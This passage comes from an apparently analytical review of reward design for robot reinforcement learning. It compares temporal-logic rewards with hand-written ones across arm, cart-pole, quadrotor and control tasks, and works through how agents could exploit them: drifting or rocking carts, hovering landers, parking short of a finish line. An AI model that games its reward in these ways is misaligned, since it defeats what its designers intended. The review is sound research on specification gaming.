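The two rewards also carried different information, since the formula mentions the table and the hand-written reward does not. The logical reward needed tuning too. A gripper 50 units short of open scores −50 while an arm 0.3 metres from the slot scores −0.3, so the gripper's score would hide the arm's. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's robustness by hand to match the other parts. They warn that the reward is "susceptible to scaling" and leave automatic rescaling to future work. *PlatoLTL* (2026)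 rescales automatically by squeezing each robustness value into the range −1 to 1 and adjusting the scale as the agent improves. Atasever and colleagues set the scale of each formula from successful robot trajectories.

Automatic translation does not prevent mistakes either. In the preprint, Li and colleagues write out the robustness of the toaster formula, but the part for "never touch the table or the toaster" takes the larger of the two clearances where the logic calls for the smaller. As printed, a gripper deep inside the toaster breaks no rule as long as it is well above the table. The published version omits the expression, and the mistake may never have been in the code.

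### What the distance rewards pay for

Li and colleagues do not report the robot arm exploiting a hand-written reward. The arithmetic below, based on the rewards they published, shows where such exploits could occur.

Both distance rewards give more reward for being farther from an obstacle, however far away it already is. In the earlier layout with the goal at (0, 0), we can compare three ten-step paths with c₁ = 1. The first goes straight through obstacle 1 to the goal. The second is the path in the earlier table. The third follows the second but continues two units past the goal and stops there, farther from both obstacles.

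| Path | Total reward, c₂ = 0.1 | Total reward, c₂ = 0.4 | Total reward, c₂ = 0.8 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through obstacle 1 | **−0.9** | 14.2 | 34.5 | −0.9 |
| Around it, stop at the goal | −1.3 | **15.3** | 37.4 | **0.1** |
| Around it, park beyond the goal | −10.4 | 11.8 | **41.3** | −1.8 |

The colliding path has the highest reward at the smallest c₂ and the retreating path at the largest, as the earlier estimate for open space suggested. The intended path has the highest reward only in between. Retreating can be worthwhile only if c₂ is more than half of c₁, but no similar threshold rules out collisions, which depend on the layout. The robustness selects the right path without any weights, which is a real advantage.

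The grid search presumably found weights in the good range on Task 1, which would explain the tie. Li and colleagues report only the best setting, which leaves out the evidence that matters most here. They trained an agent with every weight setting in the grid, and some of those agents may have cut through obstacles or backed away from the goal. The number that did would have measured how easily a designer can write an exploitable distance reward.

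Distance rewards produce this kind of behaviour in practice. Hamze, Morisawa and Yoshida (2024), in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoid Robots in Challenging Environments with Obstacle Avoidance*, rewarded a simulated humanoid for being near its destination and penalised it for being near obstacles. The robot stepped in place around its starting point. They fixed this by hand, adding a penalty for being near the start. Its weight was −0.5, compared with −0.2 for each obstacle and 0.95 for the destination.

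A more common design stops the obstacle term at a short range. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) penalises a robot arm only when one of its links comes within a set distance of the obstacle. Hao's penalty starts 8 centimetres from a pillar's surface, so the arm gains nothing by retreating further. Arms trained with this penalty kept 47.9 millimetres from the pillars on average, against 9.6 for arms that only lost reward on contact, but they took longer paths and missed a few goals at the far edge of the workspace. Li and colleagues object that their hand-written toaster reward penalises closeness to the toaster even when there is no contact, and they credit the logical reward with avoiding this. A cut-off in the hand-written reward would have removed most of the problem.

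In Task 2 and the toaster task, but not in Task 1, the distance reward falls when the arm completes a stage. Suppose the three goals in Task 2 are one unit apart, c₁ is 1, c₂ is 0.2, and the obstacles are far enough away to ignore. An arm hovering just outside the red goal gets about −0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 per step. Once it enters, green becomes the next goal and red becomes one to avoid, so the reward drops to −1 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.8. If the arm then fails to find green for 400 steps, it receives −320, whereas it would have received 80 by hovering. Finishing the sequence can still give the highest return, but an arm that learns one stage at a time is penalized for completing the first.

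The toaster reward has the same drop. Suppose c₁ is 100 per metre, c₃ is 0.1, and the toaster term is left out. A robot that hovers 4 centimetres from the slot with its gripper closed loses 4 per step. If it moves in with the gripper still closed, it loses 10 per step, because the reward now penalizes a closed gripper. The robot could easily get stuck hovering, which would look exactly like a failure to learn when to let go.

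Robustness has no such drop. The last clause of the formula is "if in the slot, then open from the next step on", and its score is the larger of the margins for not being in the slot and for being open. A closed gripper 1 centimetre inside the slot therefore scores −0.01 in metres, which is better than the −0.03 it scored while hovering 3 centimetres outside. This probably best explains why the logical reward did so well on staged tasks, though a one-time bonus for each completed stage would also help a hand-written reward. But a robot that grazes the edge of the slot and never releases the bread also scores just below zero, so average robustness can be near zero even if the robot has never made toast.

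The toaster term creates another conflict because the slot is inside the toaster. The reward pulls the arm towards the slot and pushes it away from the toaster. If c₂ exceeds c₁, the arm does best by keeping away from both. If c₂ is slightly smaller than c₁, only a weak pull towards the slot remains. The same geometry affects the formula, which can be satisfied only if the designer excludes the slot from the forbidden toaster region.

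An agent may also be able to exploit restarts. In Weihing and Eivazi's experiments, a heavy penalty on joint acceleration led the agent to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the penalties. Li and colleagues restarted Baxter's attempt whenever the robot hit the table. If a shortened attempt stopped adding up negative rewards, Baxter could have scored higher by hitting the table early.

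### Better learning, with no count of gaming

The group continued to present logic as a remedy for exploitation. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, describe faulty rewards as "prone to exploitation by the learning agent". The first paper provides little evidence about exploitation, as sorting its agents by training reward and intended result shows.

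| | Intended result high | Intended result low |
|---|---|---|
| **Training reward high** | Logical reward on Task 1, Task 2 and the toaster | No agent known to belong here |
| **Training reward low** | No agent reported | Discrete reward on Task 2 |
| **Training reward not reported** | Tuned distance reward on Task 1 | Distance rewards on Task 2 and the toaster |

Specification gaming belongs in the top right cell. The two distance agents in the bottom right might belong there instead, if they hovered short of a goal and collected a good reward, or they might have learned nothing. Their training rewards would distinguish these two cases, but Li and colleagues plot only robustness.

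The logical agents on the simulated arm could not have landed in the top right cell, because their training reward and their score are the same number. An arm that swung through the goal on its last step would count as a success. Only the toaster trials could have revealed a logical agent gaming its formula, and this happened in none of the ten attempts.

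## The drifting cart: a named exploit and a formula written to remove it

Li and colleagues warned about exploitation in general terms. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), Balakrishnan and Deshmukh name a specific exploit of a hand-written reward, write an STL formula to prevent it, and train agents on both rewards.

The exploit occurs in cart-pole, a common practice problem in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a straight track. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole from falling over.

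### Why the cart drifts

In the standard version, documented in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or 500 steps have passed. The usual source code, which Google (2020) reproduces, sets each step to 0.02 seconds, so a full episode lasts 10 seconds.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh give the hand-written reward in a slightly different form:

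reward = 1 if the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise.

A pole balances on a cart moving at a steady speed just as it does on a cart at rest, so the agent doesn't need to stop the cart to keep the pole up. A cart that drifts from the centre at 0.15 units a second is 1.5 units away after 10 seconds, still inside the limit, and has earned the full 500 points. A cart that stays at the centre also earns 500, so, as in the boat race, the training reward is the same for the behaviour the designer wanted and the one the designer didn't want.

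The drifting cart would run off the 2.4-unit track after 16 seconds, but training episodes end before then. The agent also has little incentive to plan for the edge, because Balakrishnan and Deshmukh use a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces a penalty one second (50 steps) in the future to about 8% of its value.

They call the drift an example of "reward hacking" because gradual drift can be unsafe in a physical machine. Gymnasium's stated goal is to keep the pole upright for as long as possible, and a drifting cart does that for the whole episode. The drift is therefore gaming only if the designer also wanted the cart to stay in place.

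### The formula and what it still allows

Their formula for the intended behaviour is

□( ◇(|speed| < 0.01) ∧ |angle| < 2° ∧ |position| < 0.5 ).

The formula requires the pole to stay within 2° of upright and the cart to stay within half a unit of the centre. It also requires that, at every moment, the cart is almost at rest either then or later.

The drifting cart violates this formula. It leaves the half-unit band after 0.5 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.3 seconds and ends with a position margin of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. This is the lowest margin of any part of the formula, so the episode's robustness under the classical minimum and maximum rule is also −1.0.

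The speed condition, "always eventually slow," is weaker than it looks because over a whole episode it depends only on the last step. No later moment remains at that step, so the cart must be slow then, and if it is, the condition also holds at every earlier step. Li and colleagues' "eventually always" formula for the robot arm also depends only on the last step.

A cart can therefore satisfy the formula while moving almost all the time. Suppose it rocks 0.3 units to each side of the centre, with a full swing every 8 seconds. It never leaves the band, and a swing this slow tilts the pole by only about 1°. After 10 seconds it is at a turning point, where its speed is zero, and it has travelled 1.5 units, as far as the drifting cart.

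| Behaviour over 10 seconds | Hand-written reward | Classical robustness of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 500 | 0.01 |
| Rock 0.3 units to each side | 500 | 0.01 |
| Drift at 0.15 units a second | 500 | −1.0 |

These figures are this report's own calculations, which treat the motion as smooth and ignore the first moments of the episode. Unlike the hand-written reward, the formula scores drifting differently from the other two behaviours. But it gives the rocking cart the same score as the cart at rest, because the speed margin cannot exceed 0.01 and the minimum rule keeps only the smallest margin.

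Whether rocking matters is again up to the designer. It would not take the cart off the track, but it would wear out a real machine. A designer who wanted the cart to stay still would have to add another condition.

### Robustness over a short window

Li and colleagues gave the agent one robustness value at the end of each episode. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object that such a value affects every step equally, whether or not the step helped. They propose computing robustness over short stretches of the episode instead.

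The agent stores its steps until it has filled a window of fixed length, which is 15 steps (0.3 seconds) for the cart. For a formula of the form "always φ", the method drops the outer "always" and scores each step separately:

reward at step t = robustness of φ over the steps from t to the end of the window.

They call this bounded horizon nominal robustness, or BHNR. The agent learns from these rewards once the window is full, so the feedback arrives only a fraction of a second late. The method works with any learning algorithm that accepts delayed rewards.

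The window makes "eventually slow" mean slow within the next 0.3 seconds at most, instead of at some point in the rest of the episode. At the last step of a window, it means slow immediately.

For the cart, the two researchers also replaced the classical scoring rule with one from *Temporal Logic as Filtering* (Rodionova, Bartocci and colleagues, 2015). Its scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never received the −1.0 in the table above. A basic condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, "and" takes the minimum, and "eventually" scores the share of the window in which its condition holds. A cart drifting steadily at 0.15 units a second gets 0 at every step, because it is never slow.

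In the simulator, however, the cart can't move at a steady speed, because the agent must push it at every step. With the standard force of 10 and a total mass of 1.1, each push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2 units a second, which is about 20 times the formula's limit of 0.01. The next table shows a shortened window of five steps for a cart whose speed alternates between 0.2 and 0, with the pole and the position inside their limits. It assumes that the code follows the published definitions.

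| Step | Speed | Slow? | Slow steps from here to the end of the window | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.0 | Yes | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | No | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.0 | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |

This cart drifts right at an average of 0.1 units per second. Over many 15-step windows it earns about half a point per step, close to the maximum for any cart, because every push from rest takes the speed out of the slow range. A cart whose velocity alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 stays in place but earns nothing, because its speed is never below 0.01.

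The speed condition, which Balakrishnan and Deshmukh added to deal with drift, therefore does not detect it. The position condition does, and the drifting cart stops earning after 5 seconds, when it leaves the half-unit band. But the cart can keep earning half a point per step for the whole episode if it reverses near the edge and shuttles across the band. A cart whose speed runs through 0, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 in turn stays near its place and earns the same, so the formula again gives the same reward to a wandering cart and one that does not drift.

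### Tighter limits, and the reply to that objection

Since the position condition removes the drift, the comparison is partly between a loose limit and a tight one.

| Condition | Hand-written reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pole angle | Within 12° | Within 2° |
| Cart position | Within 2 units | Within 0.5 units |
| Cart speed | Not mentioned | Below 0.01 at some point |

The agents received different information about the task. A person could add "stay within half a unit" to the hand-written reward without temporal logic, by changing one number. The changed reward would also give the drifting cart −10 per step from 3.3 seconds on.

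Balakrishnan and Deshmukh anticipate this objection and reply that stricter limits would leave the agent with too few states that give a positive reward, which would slow training. This concern is reasonable for hand-written rewards in general, but it applies equally to their formula. Under the scoring rule they used for the cart, the formula gives 0 outside the same tight limits, and its speed condition makes rewarded steps even rarer.

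The concern also seems small for this task. The cart starts within 0.05 units of the centre, so it always begins inside the half-unit band. The pole starts within 0.05 radians (2.9°) of upright, so it begins inside the 2° limit about 70% of the time. Training an agent on a hand-written reward with the formula's limits would have tested the reply directly, but the paper reports no such run.

A designer could also discourage drift by lowering the reward gradually as the cart moves away from the centre, while still rewarding the same states. For example, the reward within the original limits could be 1 − |position| ÷ 2, which falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at two units. The cart that stays at the centre would still earn 500, the rocking cart about 450 and the drifting cart about 310. Unlike the original reward and the formula, this reward ranks the three behaviours in the order a designer would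 probably want.

It is also unclear which hand-written reward the comparison used. *Structured Reward Functions using STL*, a two-page abstract from the same year (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019), describes the same experiment with the same formula, but its hand-written reward is 1 for every step with the pole within 5° of upright. That reward has no position term, so it gives the agent even less reason to stay near the centre.

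### Longer episodes, but no measure of drift

Both cart-pole agents used the same settings and the same learning algorithm, Double DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh repeated the training with several random seeds, though they don't say how many, and plotted averages with 95% confidence intervals. In these respects the experiment is a proper comparison of the two rewards.

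They plot average episode duration and average reward. The agent trained on the formula kept the pole up for longer from early in training. Their conference poster, *Structured Rewarding using STL*, adds that this agent collected a larger total reward than the other. Neither document states whether the reward curves show each agent's own training reward or a common one. The curves are not comparable if each shows the agent's own reward. If both show the hand-written reward, the reward graph mostly repeats the duration graph, since that reward is nearly a count of the steps.

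Episode duration is a fair test of balancing. The agent trained on the formula lasted longer, even though duration is close to what the hand-written reward encourages. But duration cannot reveal the drift exploit, because an agent that has mastered slow drifting also lasts the full 500 steps. The shorter episodes of the agent trained on the hand-written reward point to a failure to learn, either because the pole fell or because the cart moved so fast that it ran off the track, which loses reward.

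Balakrishnan and Deshmukh write that agents trained on cart-pole typically drift, but they give no drift figures for either of their own agents, such as the cart's position or average speed at the end of an episode. A few hundred test episodes of 20 seconds would have been enough to check for drift, since a cart drifting at 0.15 units a second runs off the track in that time.

The experiment is therefore evidence that this formula helped an agent learn to balance. The case that it reduces gaming rests on the argument that a formula with a position limit should rule out drift. That argument is sound, but it applies to any reward with the same limit.

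### The quadrotor

The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that had to fly to a randomly chosen point. The agent set the propellers directly, 200 times a second, and learned with PPO. The hand-written reward came from Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*:

reward = −(0.004 × distance to the goal + 0.0002 × tilt + 0.0003 × rate of turning + 0.0005 × speed).

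Balakrishnan and Deshmukh take these weights as a hint that Hwangbo and colleagues experimented extensively, but they cite no account of the tuning.

The formula requires that, at every moment, the drone come within 5 centimetres of the goal in the next 5 seconds, and that it never turn faster than 5° a second. This time the researchers used the classical scoring rule with a window of 100 steps, which covers only half a second, a tenth of the time the formula allows. If the drone is 3 metres from the goal and approaching at 1 metre a second, it will arrive in time, but it will still be 2.5 metres away at the end of the window, so the position part scores 0.05 − 2.5 = −2.45. In practice, this part of the reward depends on how far the drone will be from the goal half a second later, so it resembles the hand-written reward more than the formula suggests.

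At 3 metres, the position term of the hand-written reward is −0.012, about 200 times smaller than the formula's reward, so Balakrishnan and Deshmukh normalised both rewards before plotting them. The agent trained on the formula learned faster and reached a higher normalised value. They conclude that the formula "performs much better than a hand-engineered reward function".

The graph cannot show this because each curve measures a different reward, even after normalising puts them on one scale. A reward that climbs from −1000 to −100 can give the same normalised curve as one that climbs from −0.02 to −0.002, and neither curve shows how close the drone came to its goal. The final distance to the goal, the share of flights that arrived within 5 seconds or the number of crashes would have allowed a comparison. The agent's observations include a collision signal, but neither reward uses it.

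The experiment also involves no named exploit, so even a clear win would have been evidence about learning, not gaming. Like Li and colleagues, the researchers warn that robustness is sensitive to the scales of the quantities in the formula, and they add that mixed scales can make training erratic. They also acknowledge in the poster that the method does not guarantee a good policy for systems as complex as a quadrotor.

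In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (2023), Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues list their group's 2019 method among heuristics that do not guarantee that the best policy satisfies the specification. Their new reward comes from a finite-state machine, much like a reward machine, and they prove that maximizing it also maximizes the probability of completing the task within the time limit. They tested policies 100 times at regular intervals, over five training runs, and counted how often each one satisfied the specification. The cart and quadrotor experiments lacked such a count, but the 2023 paper compared only logical rewards.

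## Eight control tasks under six rewards

The cart and quadrotor experiments compared two rewards at a time, partly on mismatched scales. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six rewards and scored all the agents on one scale. This is probably the broadest published comparison of logical and hand-written rewards.

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) first appeared as a preprint with five tasks: driving a lap, driving a lap behind another car, landing a spacecraft, and walking on two legs over flat or broken ground. The journal version adds three tasks and reports the same success rates for the original five. The numbers below come from the journal version.

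### Safety, target and comfort

Each task is a list of safety, target and comfort requirements. Safety requirements must hold at every step. Each task has exactly one target, which the agent must either reach once or reach and hold until the end. Comfort requirements should hold as often as possible.

| Task | Safety | Target | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | Never hit a wall | Complete a lap | Keep to the centre, drive at 2 to 3.5 metres a second, steer gently and smoothly |
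| Following a vehicle | Never hit a wall or the car ahead | Complete a lap | Keep a set distance, steer gently and smoothly |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | Avoid the obstacle above the pad, stay within the side limits | Land on the pad and stay | Limit tilt and spin |
| Bipedal walker, flat and hardcore | Never fall or hit an obstacle | Reach the end of the course | Keep the body level and steady, keep moving |
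| Cart-pole with obstacle (journal only) | Stay on the track, keep the pole up, avoid the obstacle | Reach a target area and stay | Keep the pole near upright |
| Ant and humanoid (journal only) | Keep the body off the ground | Reach a goal position | Walk fast enough, face the goal, use small joint commands |

Some of these requirements conflict. A car that always steers gently can't take a sharp turn, so on some tracks it would hit a wall. In the cart-pole task, the cart must tip the pole off balance to pass under the obstacle hanging over the track.

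### The six rewards

The expert reward is the hand-written one that came with each environment. According to the notes for the experiment code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *reward_shaping* page, it comes from engineered shaping in most but not all of the environments.

The other five rewards are computed from the list of requirements. Two are the logical rewards from the previous two sections. The agent gets TLTL robustness once, at the end of the episode, while BHNR scores a short sliding window. Two more are weighted sums of separate scores for each requirement. One weights every requirement 1, and the other weights safety 1, the target 1/2 and comfort 1/4. The fifth is the researchers' own method, HPRS (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping).

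The five computed rewards start from the same list, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of how they combine it, which the earlier experiments left open. The expert reward uses different information, and nothing suggests that it includes the researchers' comfort limits.

For each task and reward, Berducci and colleagues trained ten policies from different random seeds and tested each policy in 50 episodes, for a total of 500. They used PPO for the ant and humanoid tasks and SAC, another standard algorithm, for the rest. They tuned SAC's settings on the expert reward, so any bias from the tuning should favour that reward.

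### How HPRS builds its reward

HPRS starts from a base reward of 1 for each step that ends with the target met and 0 for every other step. An episode stops at the first safety violation, so a crashed agent can earn nothing more. The base reward is correct but sparse, and in hard tasks an untrained agent may never earn it.

HPRS therefore adds potential shaping, the technique from the boat race that rewards changes in a number attached to each state, the potential. To compute the potential, HPRS first scores every requirement. Safety scores are 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Target and comfort scores run from 0 at the worst possible violation to 1 when the condition holds. HPRS then multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes and adds up the products. For a task with one safety requirement, this comes to

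potential = S × (1 + T × (1 + C)),

where S is the safety score, T the target score and C the sum of the comfort scores. In the driving task, T is the fraction of the lap completed and C can reach 5.

| State of the car | S | T | C | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, driving comfortably | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Halfway, driving comfortably | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Halfway, in a sharp turn | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
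| Halfway, hitting the wall | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| At the finish, driving comfortably | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Comfort adds nothing to the reward after a crash and little early in the lap. The car loses 1 point when it enters the sharp turn and regains it when it straightens out, so it can be briefly uncomfortable on the way to the target without a lasting penalty. A weighted sum cannot do this in the same way, because it gives comfort the same weight whether or not the car is safe.

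The ranking is less strict than the word "hierarchical" suggests. Halfway round, the comfortable car gets 2.5 of its 4 points from comfort and only 0.5 from progress itself. The ranking doesn't guarantee safety either, because a collision only lowers the agent's reward, as other failures do. A later variant in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) makes safety a constraint on training and uses HPRS only for target and comfort.

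### What potential shaping guarantees

Potential shaping is a remedy for one form of gaming. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs like this to shaping rewards that do not come from a potential.

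The reason potentials help is a cancellation. Over an episode, the shaping rewards add up to

(Ψ₁ − Ψ₀) + (Ψ₂ − Ψ₁) + … + (Ψ_T − Ψ_{T−1}) = Ψ_T − Ψ₀,

where Ψ_t is the potential after step t. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the route drops out and circling earns nothing. If all episodes also start and end at the same potentials, shaping adds the same amount to every policy and can't change which is best. It only helps the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates already contain the potential.

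Berducci and colleagues give a proof that HPRS has the same best policy as the base reward. The published proof has two gaps, and both matter for whether an agent could game HPRS.

After the intermediate potentials cancel, the final potential Ψ_T remains, and it differs between policies. The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 once the episode is over, but the published formula doesn't do this. A car that parks at 95% of the lap with four of its five comfort scores at 1 and the speed score at 0 therefore ends with a potential of 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75. A car that crosses the line while steering hard, with a comfort sum of 2, ends with a potential of 4 and earns the base reward of 1, for a total of 5, which is less than the parked car gets. Finishing comfortably earns 8, so the best policy still finishes, but an agent that has not learned to drive well could settle for parking.

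The other gap is that the proof assumes later rewards count in full, while the training used a discount factor of 0.99. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the general form of the shaping reward, which multiplies the new state's potential by the discount factor. HPRS as published leaves that factor out, so the potentials no longer cancel in the discounted sum, and the agent in effect earns about 1% of its current potential at every step.

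This leak may be useful because the base reward does not include comfort. If the proof covered the training as run, comfort requirements could only break ties between policies that reach the target equally well. With the leak, driving comfortably earns reward throughout the lap, but comfort can also compete with reaching the target.

### A score of 1.25 for a lander that never lands

Returns from six rewards are not comparable, so Berducci and colleagues define a policy assessment metric. An episode scores

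An episode scores 1 if it meets every safety requirement, plus 1/2 if it reaches the target, plus 1/4 times the share of steps on which each comfort requirement holds, averaged over those requirements.

The maximum score is 1.75. Every episode that is both safe and complete scores at least 1.5, and all others score less. The lander is an example of how an episode can score below 1.5. According to the preprint, it has unlimited fuel and no altitude limit, and an episode lasts up to 600 steps, so it can stay in the air until time runs out.

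| Lander's episode | Safety | Target | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands smoothly and stays | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Lands and stays, breaking both comfort limits throughout | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hovers upright until time runs out | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Flies upright into the obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The metric ranks these single episodes sensibly, but its averages are less reliable. A lander that lands smoothly half the time and hits the obstacle the other half averages 1.0, below the 1.25 of a lander that never tries to land. Whether that order is right depends on how bad a crash is. The learning curves plot this average, but Berducci and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture everything and also report each class of requirements separately.

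No agent trained on the metric, which they call "external" and "unbiased", but it is built from the same requirements, with the same thresholds, that define HPRS and the four other computed rewards. The second weighted sum also uses the metric's weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The expert reward is the only one not defined by these requirements, which puts it at a disadvantage, above all on comfort, where the metric measures whether a walker's body stays within 5° of level. The safety and target conditions are fairer, because anyone who wants a lander to land would accept them.

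### Safe agents that do not finish

Each cell below gives the share of test episodes that met all safety requirements, then the share that were also complete.

| Task | Expert | TLTL | BHNR | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.73 |
| Following a vehicle | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
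| Lunar lander | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Walker, flat | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Walker, hardcore | 0.84 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Cart-pole | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
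| Ant | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.07 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.74 |

The TLTL lander stayed safe in 92% of episodes but never completed the task. The TLTL agent was also the safest of the six hardcore walkers, at 98%, but never reached the end of the course.

| Reward | Safe and complete | Safe, not complete | Unsafe |
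|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| TLTL | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| BHNR | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| Equal weights | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Decreasing weights | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| HPRS | 87% | 7% | 6% |

Four of the five rewards computed from the requirements did far worse than the hand-written reward, and the two earlier logical rewards, TLTL and BHNR, did worst. The fifth, HPRS, did about as well as the hand-written reward overall. Agents trained with HPRS completed cart-pole, the lander, the hardcore walker and vehicle following more often, and the other four tasks less often. The largest gaps are on the hardcore walker (0.85 for HPRS against 0.29) and the humanoid (0.74 for HPRS against 0.99).

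Berducci and colleagues write that HPRS is within 5% of the best reward on every task. This is true only in another column, which weights completed episodes by comfort. In that column, the humanoid scores 0.28 with HPRS and 0.23 with the expert reward, although the expert-trained humanoid reached its goal far more often.

The table gives averages across seeds but not the spread between them. The expert reward's 0.29 on the hardcore walker could mean that about three of the ten training runs succeeded, or that every run succeeded about 30% of the time. The TLTL zeros are less ambiguous, since they mean that none of the ten runs ever finished.

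### Masked requirements, or a penalty that arrives late

Berducci and colleagues attribute the TLTL and BHNR results to using a single formula. They argue that when one score covers many requirements, the dominant requirement masks the rest, and the agent either rushes at the target and becomes unsafe or settles into "over-conservative behavior that never achieves task completion".

The claim that single-formula rewards make agents over-cautious fits the TLTL results in six of the eight tasks. There is less evidence that they make agents reckless. The TLTL car may have been reckless, since it finished most of the laps it survived. The BHNR agents were mostly unsafe and finished nothing, but a humanoid that falls over in every episode may not have learned to stand. Over-caution also appeared with the two weighted sums, under which the humanoid stayed up in 88% and 95% of episodes but never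 reached its goal. A sum gives credit for each requirement separately, so standing still and upright may have earned a large reward.

Masking is a plausible cause, but the published settings suggest another that Berducci and colleagues do not discuss. The TLTL agent receives its robustness as a reward only once, at the end of the episode, and the discount of 0.99 shrinks a reward 600 steps away to 0.24% of its value. For example, a lander might score −0.5 both for hovering half a unit from the pad until time runs out and for hitting the obstacle at that distance after 100 steps, but +0.1 for a good landing.

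| Outcome | Robustness | Arrives at step | Value at the start of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and stay | +0.1 | 600 | +0.0002 |
| Hover until time runs out | −0.5 | 600 | −0.0012 |
| Hit the obstacle | −0.5 | 100 | −0.18 |

Landing still earns the most reward, but only 0.0014 more than hovering, while a crash loses 0.18. An agent that tries to land does better than one that hovers only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time, so almost any learner would stay in the air. The agents in the toaster experiment of Li and colleagues did not face this problem, because their algorithm compared whole attempts by their final scores. Berducci and colleagues rebuilt the TLTL and BHNR rewards for newer algorithms and mention that it is difficult to reproduce them faithfully.

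Whether the hovering lander is gaming its reward depends on whether we treat robustness or discounted return as the reward. Its robustness is negative because the formula includes landing, so by that measure it scored badly and failed to learn. Its discounted return, which SAC maximises, is very close to the best possible even though it never lands, so by that measure it looks much more like specification gaming.

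How the formula treats comfort could also change the answer. Berducci and colleagues describe the TLTL formula as a conjunction of the task's requirements, but they don't say how they translated the requirement of comfort "as often as possible". If the formula requires comfort at every step, a landing that exceeds the spin limit by 0.6 for an instant scores −0.6, worse than the hovering lander's −0.5. The formula itself would then rank hovering above that landing, with or without a discount.

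Three kinds of data would show whether the TLTL agent failed to learn or its reward is at fault. The first is each agent's own training return, which the success table leaves out. The second is the return of the successful HPRS landings when re-scored with the TLTL formula. If those landings earn a clearly higher discounted return than the hovering agent's episodes, the TLTL agent failed to learn. If they earn about the same or less, its reward is at fault. The third is the flight path, since "safe but not complete" covers both a lander that hovers and one that touches down gently beside the pad.

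Part of this can be done with public material. The code notes on Ecosyste.ms provide trained agents for HPRS and the expert reward, which anyone could re-score, and they point to the training logs on a public archive. They don't provide the trained TLTL agents, so getting the flight paths would require new training runs.

The same doubt applies to the expert reward. The lander trained on it stayed safe but didn't complete the task in 26% of episodes, and the hardcore walker did the same in 55%. Berducci and colleagues attribute the gap to the training budget, within which they say HPRS gives a better learning signal. That would be a learning failure, but they don't show the returns under the expert reward, and an agent that had learned to collect reward without finishing would produce the same two percentages.

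### What the comfort requirements changed

In another experiment, Berducci and colleagues trained HPRS agents with and without the comfort requirements and measured how often each requirement held. These rows show the main patterns.

| Requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Flat walker: body level | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Hardcore walker: body level | 0.70 | 0.29 |
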